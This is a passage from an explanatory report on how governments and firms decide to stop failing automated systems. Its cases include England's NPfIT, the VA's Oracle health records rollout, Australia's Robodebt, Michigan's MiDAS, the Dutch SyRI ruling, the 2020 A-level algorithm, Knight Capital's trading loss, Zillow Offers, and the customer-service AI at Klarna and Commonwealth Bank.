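| £6.4 billion | Spending up to March 2011 |
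| £7.3 billion | Spending up to March 2012 |
| £9.3 billion | The Department's 2013 forecast up to the end of the contracts, without the Lorenzo costs still under negotiation |
| £9.8 billion | The same forecast up to the end of the systems' working lives |

The first and last figures cover different costs, so the difference between them should not be treated as a saving. The 2013 forecasts leave out Lorenzo's future costs and anything the Department might owe Fujitsu, but include an extension of the N3 contract that the 2011 estimate left out. The Department itself warned against comparing its figures directly with the auditors'.

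Its estimate of benefits is even weaker. By March 2012 the Department counted £3.7 billion in benefits, about half of what the programme had cost, and it forecast £10.7 billion over the systems' lives, which would exceed total costs by £0.9 billion. But two-thirds of the benefits were still to come, and some of those already counted were extrapolated from a sample of trusts or consisted of staff time saved, which does not necessarily save money. Computer Weekly's *Costs of NPfIT significantly greater than benefits, says Department of Health* reports that the National Audit Office saw considerable uncertainty in the forecast. Another version of the statement, described in Digital Health's *NPfIT to cost £10 billion* (2013), put the final cost at £10 billion and the benefits at £10.1 billion. The costs missing from the forecast could easily turn such a small surplus into a loss.

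### The American system that paused

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres, stopped its own records programme in 2023 and later restarted it. It had hired Cerner in 2018 to replace VistA, its old records system, with the product the US military uses. The contract had a ceiling of $10 billion. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022 and took over the work.

The first hospital switched in October 2020 and four more followed in 2022. By the end of August 2022, the VA's inspector general had counted 360 major incidents, about one every two days. These were outages, severe slowdowns, and functions that were missing or did not work. LeDoux's *Nine additional VA facilities to go live with Electronic Health Record system* reports that the inspector general also found that problems with the system had affected 149 patients at one hospital. The Hospitalist cites an investigation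 by The Spokesman-Review and The Washington Post that linked the system to more than 4,400 cases of patient harm and six deaths. The newspapers found that the system "played a role", which is weaker than saying it was the cause. VistA presumably played a role in some harm too, but the count is still high for a handful of hospitals.

In April 2023 the VA halted further installations because, according to GAO, veterans and clinicians had complained that the system was not meeting expectations. The pause protected patients elsewhere, but the five hospitals that already had the system kept using it while it was being repaired. The VA made one exception to the pause, for a hospital near Chicago that it shares with the military, which switched to the system in March 2024.

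During the pause, the VA renegotiated its contract, replacing a longer commitment with annual options and adding stronger performance requirements, according to GovCIO Media's *Department of Veterans Affairs EHR Rollout Tracker*. In December 2024 it announced plans to resume the rollout, and four Michigan hospitals switched in April 2026. The VA added 13 sites within six months in 2026, while the first six took from October 2020 to March 2024. It planned 26 more for 2027.

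The VA justifies speeding up its rollout by saying the software has improved. DAV's *VA accelerates electronic health record rollout*, from a veterans' organisation, repeats the VA's claim of nearly two years without a major incident. Most of that record comes from six sites, so it is limited evidence of how the system will perform at dozens. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from November 2026, reports that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets, according to VA officials, but that a survey of users was unfinished. The VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations and still had no complete schedule for the programme.

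The programme has also become much more expensive, with the ceiling on Oracle's contract rising from $10 billion to more than $16 billion and then, in 2026, to $27 billion. Oracle's chief executive told lawmakers that the programme had grown in scope (Hughes, 2026, *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*). In November the VA's estimate for the whole programme, including the contract, was $56.5 billion, and auditors were still waiting for the records behind it (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*). In September a House committee had voted 19–0 to subpoena the company's chairman and chief executive (Graham, 2026, *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul's ballooning costs*).

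Anger from both parties has not ended the American programme, and neither have changes of government, which helped end England's. The first Trump administration signed the contract. The Biden administration paused the rollout and decided in its last weeks to resume it. When Donald Trump returned to office, his officials could blame their predecessors for the delay but hardly for choosing the system, and they sped up the rollout. A new government seems to find withdrawal easier when it can disown the original decision, though two cases are weak evidence.

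The VA had kept its supplier, the contract, the live sites and the aim of one system for every hospital, so it could restart with a decision and some repairs. England had given up that aim and ended the suppliers' exclusive regions. To revive the programme, a later minister would have needed new contracts and a way to stop trusts from choosing their own systems.

The VA could pause in 2023 because hospitals that had not switched could keep using VistA. Each installation leaves fewer hospitals with that fallback. About 3% of the VA's medical centres had switched at the time of the pause, 11% had by November 2026, and about 26% will have by the end of 2027 if the plan holds. The contract's annual options should let the VA leave without a dispute like Fujitsu's, but *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031* (Graham, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the VA sought to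 extend the contract through 2031, to cover the time until every hospital has moved off VistA.

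## Who made governments switch off welfare and grading algorithms?

In Denver and in the English health service, the organisation that ran a failing system also paid for much of the failure. Welfare algorithms mostly hurt people outside the organisation that runs them, who often have little money and no easy way to complain. Owners of these algorithms rarely switch them off without outside pressure, and in most of the cases below the pressure that worked came through the courts. Australia's government ran its debt-raising system, Robodebt, for more than four years, although government lawyers had doubted its legality before it started. England's government dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after students saw their results.

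### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government pays them less for fortnights when they earn more. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, often as one total for the year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the two. It spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as what the person had earned. If that was more than the person had reported, and they could not explain the difference, the department demanded money back.

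In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports earning nothing, then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
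| Benefit paid | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | No claim |

Averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid this person by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, so it produces a debt of $5,850 when the person owes nothing.

Averaging works for people with a steady income, but people who move on and off benefits seldom have one. The department had evidence of this problem before launch. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences, but it was still a strong reason to look further.

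The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records the case of Deanna Amato, who earned A$24,811 from a café in 2011–12 and received a student benefit for about three months of that year. The department divided her earnings by 366 days, multiplied by 14 and got A$949.05 a fortnight, which it used in place of the amounts she had reported. It concluded that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. It wrote to an address she had left in 2014, and in September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out from her accountant almost five months later.

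After she sued, officials asked the café and her bank for records and received them within two weeks. They recalculated the debt as A$1.48 and found that the government had failed to pay her A$482.83 for an earlier fortnight.

Robodebt was only partly automated by then, and people had handled her case throughout. A compliance officer phoned her twice, left messages and imposed the debt 53 minutes after the second call. When she complained, another officer did a quality check, noticed that the department had used the wrong dates, and cut the debt to A$2,504.42. Neither officer questioned the averaging, because they had instructions to treat it as accurate enough if the person did not explain the difference.

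### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefit law, advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft proposal. The version that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed in February 2015 still noted that the law would need to change. A month later, the version sent to a Cabinet committee stated that no legislation was needed and that the government would assess income as before. The committee approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

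The table measures each warning against 19 November 2019, when the department told staff to stop raising debts from averaging alone.

| Warning | Date | Time before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Social Services lawyers doubt that averaging is legal | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reports flaws to her managers | Early 2016 | More than 3½ years |
| Claimants and campaigners publicise false debts | December 2016 | Almost 3 years |
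| A tribunal member rules that averaging does not prove a debt | March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| A law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | August 2018 | 15 months |
| A government solicitor expects a claimant to win in court | March 2019 | 8 months |
| The Solicitor-General advises that averaging breaks the law | September 2019 | About 2 months |

The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. By then the press had published many stories of false debts. Under this pressure, the department paused the system, renamed it and added a manual step before staff could use averaging, but it still allowed averaging, which was the underlying fault. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about individual claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal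 Commission called an abuse of power.

That January the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice along with newer, more favourable advice, and incorrectly attributed the difference to a change in the proposal. In April, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. The inquiry therefore helped the government defend Robodebt for another two and a half years. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for evidence, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legally requiring departments to help with such investigations and strengthening the Ombudsman's powers to obtain information.

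Human Services had even less legal advice than Social Services. In January 2017, 18 months after launch, its acting secretary asked for legal advice and learned that the department had never obtained any on Robodebt's use of averaging. The Royal Commission found that the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, then stopped the request. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined this and other allegations and concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

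Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled against averaging in March 2017. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the department could accept each loss, cancel that person's debt and carry on. The department did not bring an appeal of its own, which would have risked a public ruling. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports the explanation given by the manager of the department's appeals branch, who said staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a heavy workload, but it does not explain why nobody picked out the decisions in which the tribunal found the department's method invalid.

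Carney also published an article, which helped prompt Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In draft advice in August 2018, the firm concluded that averaging was not permissible. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commissioner's finding that the advice "was never put into final form or acted on".

### The claimant the government could not pay off

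Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, began two test cases in 2019. In the first, Madeleine Masterton's, a government solicitor told the department in March that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

Amato sued in June, and in August the department tried the same thing again, waiving her A$1.48 debt and repaying the A$1,769.87 it had taken from her. Paying off claimants this way cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the department was collecting, as long as few people sued. But Amato could still claim interest on her money, and her lawyers continued the case.

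In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The department kept using the process for about two more months. On 19 November it told staff in an internal email that it would stop, according to Carney (2019). On the same day the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. Six days later the government conceded Amato's case, just before trial. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government admitted that the averaged debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. It also agreed to pay her A$92 in interest.

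Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, describe how their clients led the successful legal challenge. The dates support their account, but the class action and the Solicitor-General's advice came so close together that nobody outside government can separate their effects. The advice alone had not stopped the system at once. The change in November was that a judge was about to decide the question in public.

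The minister, Stuart Robert, called the change one of a series of "refinements" and said the government made "no apologies" for collecting debts, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in 'robo-debt' benefits programme*. In May 2020 the government said it would refund the money. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Several people had killed themselves while the department was pursuing them.

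### How the Royal Commission raised the price

In that 2021 judgment, the judge approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

In 2022 a new Labor government set up the Royal Commission, which had the power to compel evidence and published thousands of documents, many of which had not come out in the class action. The Commissioner reported in July 2023 that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's legal weakness. Two members of the class action then sought to reopen the settlement by alleging misfeasance in public office. They had to show that officials knew their actions were unlawful or did not care, and were at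 least reckless about the harm.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and the first settlement. The Federal Court of Australia approved the deal in June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, it could reach A$548.5 million, according to the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The new settlement also covers some relatives of people who died, so the two settlements do not pay for exactly the same losses, but most of the increase seems to come from better evidence of what officials knew. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Rowland, blamed "the former Liberal government", so here too a change of government made it easier to admit a failure.

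In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that, of the six people referred to it, two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It concluded that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not recommend prosecuting anyone, because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

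### Why Australian officials carried on

Their usual defence was that the government had always used averaging. This was only partly true, because staff had seldom averaged incomes before 2015, and when they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that earnings were steady. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not reply to the department, so averaging, which was meant as a last resort, was bound to become routine.

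The department also denied that the system made errors. About 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% errors. Both sides were using a poor measure, because the 80% included false debts that arose when someone never answered and the department averaged their income.

Tudge believed the Cabinet's decision bound him, though the Royal Commission pointed out that he could have investigated and taken the problem to a more senior minister. Below him, officials were under pressure to deliver the promised savings, and some were afraid to pass on bad news. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot's results but never sent it to the secretary in writing.

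The expected savings were also shrinking, because the department had overestimated both the number and size of debts and had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The Royal Commission found that it became apparent the scheme would never save as much as promised. The government therefore had reason to reconsider on budget grounds alone, long before any court became involved.

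### Michigan: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake, with harsher consequences. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning wages while claiming them.

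The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to the money. If the person did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. Robodebt had treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. MiDAS treated it as evidence of dishonesty, even though a person might not have replied because they had moved house. Michigan law set a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone wrongly found to have been overpaid $3,000 was billed $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

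Claimants and the car workers' union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the US Department of Labor also raised concerns. Later that year the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings, but it kept MiDAS because it needed the system to process ordinary claims.

The state measured how badly the function had performed only afterwards. In a first review of about 22,000 automatic findings, it reversed 93%. A fuller review in 2017 covered both the automatic findings and those with some staff involvement.

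| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases reviewed | Share the agency found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was roughly half as high with human involvement, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in difficulty. A process that wrongly accuses 44% of the people it finds guilty is still indefensible. Judging by these error rates, the questionnaires and the wage comparison seem to have been faulty, as well as the automation.

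The agency could have produced these figures in 2014 by having staff recheck a few hundred findings. It had little incentive to do so, because penalties brought in money and it had cut staff when it introduced the software. People it had accused filed another lawsuit in 2015 seeking damages from the state. Michigan argued for years that they could not sue it for violating its own constitution. The state's supreme court ruled against it in 2022, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

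### Winning without proving an error

Dutch campaigners campaigned against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud that Redden and colleagues date to 2014–2020. It combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and picked out people for investigators to look at. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The campaigners did not have to show that anyone had been wrongly accused.

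Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the Dutch government in 2018 over SyRI, its fraud-detection system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to intrude on private life only if the intrusion is lawful, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise learn to evade it, and did not tell people that it was analysing their data. The court therefore could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants. It held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and that the law had no binding force.

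Under this reasoning, the secrecy that usually protects an algorithm's owner became a problem for the government. The government decided in April 2020 not to appeal. It had used SyRI in only a handful of projects, with few results, and a growing scandal over childcare benefits had made fraud detection politically dangerous. Investigators could also still find fraud in other ways, so the government lost very little by giving up SyRI.

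In Arkansas the winning argument was about procedure. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to decide how much home care disabled people on Medicaid received. The state then had nurses fill in a questionnaire, and an algorithm sorted each person into a group with a set number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain the cut to the recipient whose letter the first section describes. Questioning in court revealed that the software had mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy.

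Officials defended the algorithm as more consistent than nurses, who might give different hours of care to people with the same needs. Consistency was a reasonable aim, but a consistent formula repeats its mistakes for everyone with the same condition. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Officials tried to reinstate it through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked, and they abandoned the algorithm about three years after its use began. A ruling on procedure stops a system quickly but leaves the government free to adopt a similar one if it gives proper notice.

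Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of them learned that their budgets had fallen. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered it to. Experts for the claimants then found that the state had built the formula from a small set of records after throwing out many others as unusable. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budgets were so arbitrary that they violated the right to due process, and the state later agreed to develop a new method.

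### Four days in August

The dispute over England's exam algorithm went through the same stages of denial, criticism and retreat in less than a week. Exams were cancelled in 2020, so teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in every subject. The regulator, Ofqual, predicted the spread of grades at each school, mainly from its results in earlier years, and assigned those grades by rank. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could lose a top grade because nobody there had earned one before. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

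Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and MPs from the governing party heard from angry parents. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, ruled out changing course, arguing that teachers' grades would be inflated and unfair to students in other years. On 17 August he and Ofqual gave in, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

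Ministers had been warned in this case too. A parliamentary committee had raised concerns about fairness in July, and Scotland had dropped its own adjusted grades two days before England published its results. The English government was no better at listening to warnings, but it reversed quickly because the harm was obvious once it happened.

### Why four days in one case and four years in another?

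| System | What affected people could see | Fallback | Time from first use to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | A result on the same morning as everyone else | Teachers' grades, already collected | 4 days |
| MiDAS fraud findings | A notice or bill, sometimes years later | Decisions by staff, whose numbers had fallen | About 2 years |
| Arkansas home care | Fewer hours, with no explanation | Assessment by nurses | About 3 years |
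| Robodebt | A letter or a missing tax refund | Asking employers and banks for records | 4 years 4 months |
| SyRI | Usually nothing | Ordinary investigation | More than 5 years |

Robodebt falsely charged 433,000 people, more than the number of A-level students whose grades fell, so the number of victims does not explain the order. Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time over several years. Each had to work out alone whether the government was right about earnings that could date back to 2010, and many assumed it was. Politicians had also spent years talking about welfare cheats, so anyone who complained in public risked being called one.

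A-level students, by contrast, could compare their results with the grades their teachers had predicted on the day the results came out. They had classmates, teachers and parents to speak for them, and hardly anyone suspected them of cheating. Many were about to lose university places, so the government could not wait for the anger to fade.

These cases give little reason to think that having a fallback leads a government to switch off a system, though it lets the government act quickly once it has decided to. The government could switch off Robodebt without interrupting anyone's benefits, and when officials wanted Amato's real earnings, they had them in a fortnight. Only a forecast of savings in the budget depended on the system. England's fallback was much more disruptive. Teachers' grades produced far more top marks than usual, and universities had to find room for students they had not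 expected, but ministers accepted that disruption within days.

Five cases cannot show whether timing, sympathy or the looming deadline mattered most in England, since all of them favoured the students.

### Making the owner pay

Under the stopping rule from the first section, an operator may ignore harm to outsiders. Robodebt's accounting was worse because it counted every false debt the department collected as a saving. The program therefore looked more successful as it wrongly charged more people. MiDAS's penalties worked the same way.

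Court action reversed this. Australia had to return the A$751 million and then agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million more in the two settlements, so each extra month of Robodebt had added costs that the department was not counting. Newspapers could only embarrass the government, which tried to manage the embarrassment with a new name and a media campaign. Embarrassment was enough to end the grading algorithm in England, but there it affected government MPs in many constituencies at once.

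A lawsuit is rarely worth the money for one victim. Amato had about A$1,770 at stake. The court approved A$8.4 million in legal costs for the first class action, which no individual could have justified spending, but which came to only about A$19 for each person with a false debt. The Idaho case took 2,000 hours of legal work, which is roughly a year's work for one lawyer, or half an hour for each of the 4,000 or so people in the case.

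A group lawsuit costs little compared with the harm, but someone must first take the risk of bringing it. A union did so in Michigan, and legal aid lawyers did in Arkansas and Victoria. A commercial funder backed the later attempt to reopen the Robodebt settlement, after the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had published its evidence and the case had become much less risky. The funder will receive A$35 million from the compensation fund. The commission recommended that the government take account of legal aid lawyers' work when it next sets funding for legal aid and community legal centres. The government that runs the algorithms therefore partly controls the budget for challenging them.

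## What makes a firm withdraw an automated system?

Robodebt cost Australia's government money only once the courts became involved. A firm that trades with its own money has more reason to switch off a faulty system quickly, because it can lose that money within minutes. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is an extreme case. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff did not know what was wrong, and one of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse.

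### How Knight's rollback went wrong

The software was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for the router so that its customers could take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later investigated. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

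Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if anything started it.

Knight began installing the new code on the eight servers on 27 July 2012, a few at a time. A technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so there was time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

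When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The result was four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, nearly 19,000 trades per order. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, which would have passed the limit within the first second if they grew at a steady rate.

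Staff then tried a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left those servers with Power Peg as well.

| Stage | Servers that would respond to the flag by running Power Peg | Were orders with the flag arriving? | Servers running Power Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new code | 8 | No | 0 |
| Market open, 1 August | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| After the rollback | 8 | Yes | 8 |

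The old software had run safely for years only because nobody was sending it orders with the flag. The rollback restored that software while flagged orders were still arriving, a combination Knight had never run. Like any other change, a rollback needs to be tested with the data the system receives now. Knight could have avoided the problem by also rejecting flagged orders, or by disconnecting the router from the market.

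Disconnecting the router, which handled about 1% of trading in American shares, would have lost Knight some business, but leaving it on cost roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC found that technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight already had an automatic cut-off for some of one trading group's strategies.

Knight had not looked for such gaps after an earlier loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. Its loss the following year was about 60 times as large, and within a year of that loss Knight had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

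### Taurus: stopping before launch

The London Stock Exchange had more time to decide about Taurus, which was meant to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. The Independent reported that the Exchange's manager had expected to spend £45–50 million on it over four years. By early 1993 the project was so late that the Exchange's board asked Stewart Senior, a partner at the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, to investigate. He reported that Taurus would need another two to three years and might cost up to twice as much. Coopers & Lybrand had been deeply involved in developing Taurus, so its review was hardly independent, but it had little to gain from exaggerating the problems. The board ended the project on 11 March, and The Independent reported that the chief executive resigned.

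The Exchange had spent about £75 million on Taurus. The Herald put the cost to other City firms of building systems to connect to it at four times that, although some of their work would be reusable. On those figures, the Exchange paid a fifth of the £375 million total. Drummond's *Riding a Tiger*, a case study based on interviews, documents and press reports, calls Taurus a £500 million venture. In Parliament, an MP asked the government for an inquiry and an estimate of the losses, and a minister replied that Taurus was a private sector project (Hansard, 1993).

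Stopping Taurus was simpler than stopping the systems at Denver or in the health service because no trade had ever gone through it. The old system, Talisman, was still settling every trade, so the Exchange did not have to move records back or keep a supplier on while it found another. It needed only a board vote. The Exchange then asked the Bank of England to find an alternative. The Bank's *The CREST project* describes the preparations for Talisman's successor. That system began operating in 1996, so stopping Taurus meant relying on paper for another three years.

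Even so, some firms already depended on Taurus. Thousands of employees at stockbrokers and share registrars had trained to use it, and some smaller brokers had based their entire computer systems on its arrival. Organisations can therefore come to depend on a system before launch if they have to prepare for it. The board's vote to cancel Taurus left those brokers with systems built for it, and most of that cost did not appear in the Exchange's own accounts.

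### Zillow: when an estimate becomes an offer

Zillow, an American property website, lost money on a system that had been in use for years. Through its Zillow Offers programme, the company used software to estimate what a house would sell for, made the owner an offer, then renovated and resold the house. In October 2021 it stopped signing contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). It closed the programme in early November.

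Zillow did have a backlog, but it had also paid too much for its homes. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That averages about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by something like 8%. The whole operation lost more than $380 million in the quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

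An 8% error does little damage in a free estimate on a website but much more in an offer to buy a home, because owners choose which offers to accept. They tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. A firm whose model is right on average will therefore overpay for the homes it buys, and it will overpay by more when prices are more uncertain.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, gave a reason consistent with this when he said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding the home-buying programme would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. His explanation concerned how much money Zillow was risking as well as how good its forecasts were. Zillow kept publishing its automated estimates of home values and stopped only buying houses based on them.

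Even after closing the programme, Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but was presumably already under contract to buy. Together with the write-down, that comes to well over $500 million. The company also cut a quarter of its staff, between 1,600 and 2,000 people depending on which report of its workforce is right.

Still, Zillow was well placed to end the programme. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, it could sell the houses, and the programme had served only a small share of its customers. Homeowners could sell through an estate agent instead. Barton could have waited to see whether the forecasts improved, but Zillow would have bought thousands more houses each month.

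### What Klarna and Commonwealth Bank reversed

Firms that backtrack on AI in customer service often keep the software. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* calls Commonwealth Bank "one of many scrapping plans for automated customer support teams". But statements from the bank and from Klarna, a Swedish lender and the other well-known example, describe a narrower reversal.

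In February 2024 Klarna launched an AI assistant built with OpenAI. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and Klarna said it did the work of 700 staff. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that Klarna was hiring people so that customers could always reach a human. He later told Reuters that the company had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

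However, Klarna did not plan to give the assistant's work to the new employees. It was testing a flexible, remote workforce that Siemiatkowski hoped would replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. A Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of enquiries.

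The assistant's workload then grew, and by November 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025). According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the assistant is available in more than 25 markets, with a human agent for customers whose problem it cannot resolve. In November 2026 the company announced a second assistant, a personal one that works through messaging apps (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

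The claimed saving is hard to check. Fintech Takes found that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and to $203 million in 2024. More than half of the fall therefore had some other cause. In the first quarter of 2026 the spending was $55 million, up from $51 million a year earlier, according to Business Wire (2026). The 8% increase might be the cost of the extra people, or it might reflect more business, since the value of purchases through Klarna had grown by about 20% in 2025.

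Commonwealth Bank reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. In June 2025 it began using a voice bot that asked callers what they wanted and sent them to the right specialist. The next month it announced the cuts, claiming that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*). But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to release its call figures.

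In August the bank admitted that it had made an error and "the roles were not redundant". It apologised and let the 45 staff keep their jobs, move to others or leave with a payout, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. In its statement, the bank did not say it was removing the bot. It also did not publish the call figures, so the two accounts of them have not been reconciled. Both could be true if the bot dealt with 2,000 calls a week while customers made more calls for other reasons.

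The 45 jobs were under 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre posts, and the bank kept pursuing AI after the reversal. In February 2026 it cut 300 jobs and announced a A$90 million programme to prepare its workforce for AI, as news.com.au's *Jobs Bloodbath* (2026) reports. The timing does not prove that AI replaced those 300 people. The same month, CommBank (2026) listed improving customer experience among its uses of AI.

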